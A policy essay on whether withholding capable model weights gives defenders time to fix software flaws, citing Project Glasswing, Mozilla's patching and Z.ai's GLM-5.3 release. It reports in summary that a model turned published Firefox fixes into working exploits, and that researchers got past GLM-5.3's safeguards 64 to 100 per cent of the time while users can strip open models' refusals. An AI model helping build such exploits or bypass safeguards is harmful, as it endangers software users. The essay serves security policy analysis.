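Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence on whether defenders use the time a restriction gives them. In April 2026 the company kept the model from the public and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models reached attackers. With the model's help, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 14 months' worth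 of bugs in 30 days, including one that was 20 years old, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which wants the programme to look successful, but Mozilla's fixes show that at least one defender used early access to repair its software. The total of 10,000 vulnerabilities found is weaker evidence, because some may still be unpatched months later.

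A published fix does not protect users until they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could make a web page that let an attacker read files on any visitor's computer.

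Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between publishing and delivering a fix for a set of recent Firefox fixes, whereas companies typically take many weeks or months to repair their own systems. Once attackers have a capable model, they can use every published fix to work out how to attack users who have not yet installed it. A temporary restriction therefore has to last until users have installed the fixes, and software makers have to use that time to become permanently faster at delivering fixes. Mozilla has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

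Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that withholding Mythos Preview achieved much. Several weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. Researchers then disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, in what some called "Black October", that emergency response teams struggled to keep up. Lambert largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admits he is nervous about it.

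His evidence cannot settle the matter. Defenders had this ability for nearly five months before open models did, so we would also expect a mild outcome if the delay had worked. October's disclosures are just as ambiguous, because reported vulnerabilities could be rising because either attackers or defenders are finding more flaws. He is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since a criminal also has to reach victims and profit from them. This limits the damage a new model can do in its first weeks and gives defenders a little more time than the lag alone does.

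Z.ai got much less out of its own delay. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor, but even without their result, safeguards on an open model offer limited protection because users can remove its refusals. Z.ai could have used the two weeks better by giving the model to the makers of widely used software so they could look for security flaws, though most of them would have needed longer to find and fix them.

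On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects vulnerabilities found with AI, checks them, and passes the most urgent to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Gold Eagle could still become the main way to use a delay to fix flaws, because it would share its findings with small organisations that don't have their own access to a model.

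### Longer projects

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how long a restriction would delay AI help with biological weapons. DNA screening and vaccines take much longer to prepare than a browser repair, and a few extra months would do little for them unless the work had started well before the model appeared. Governments could pay for both now, without waiting for an agreement on open weights.

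Bringing more states into the agreement would also be slow, to judge by the UN's dialogue on AI. In the illustrative figures for a restriction by the United States and China, opportunists wait 20 months on average. That could be long enough to bring in France and South Korea if the United States and China began talks with them on the first day, but not if they first waited to see whether the restriction worked. Each state that joined during this delay would make the next one longer.

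Nobody yet collects the data that would show whether defenders are using the time a restriction gives them. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. The time defenders take is the easiest to measure. Developer states could require organisations with early access to report how many flaws they had fixed and what share of users had installed the fixes.

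A regulator could use those reports to decide whether to extend or end a restriction. Commey suggests reopening the decision if a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, if running costs fall sharply, or if defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised. The regulator should not leave this decision to the developer, because the developer earns more from hosted access while the weights stay private, even if nobody is repairing software in the meantime.
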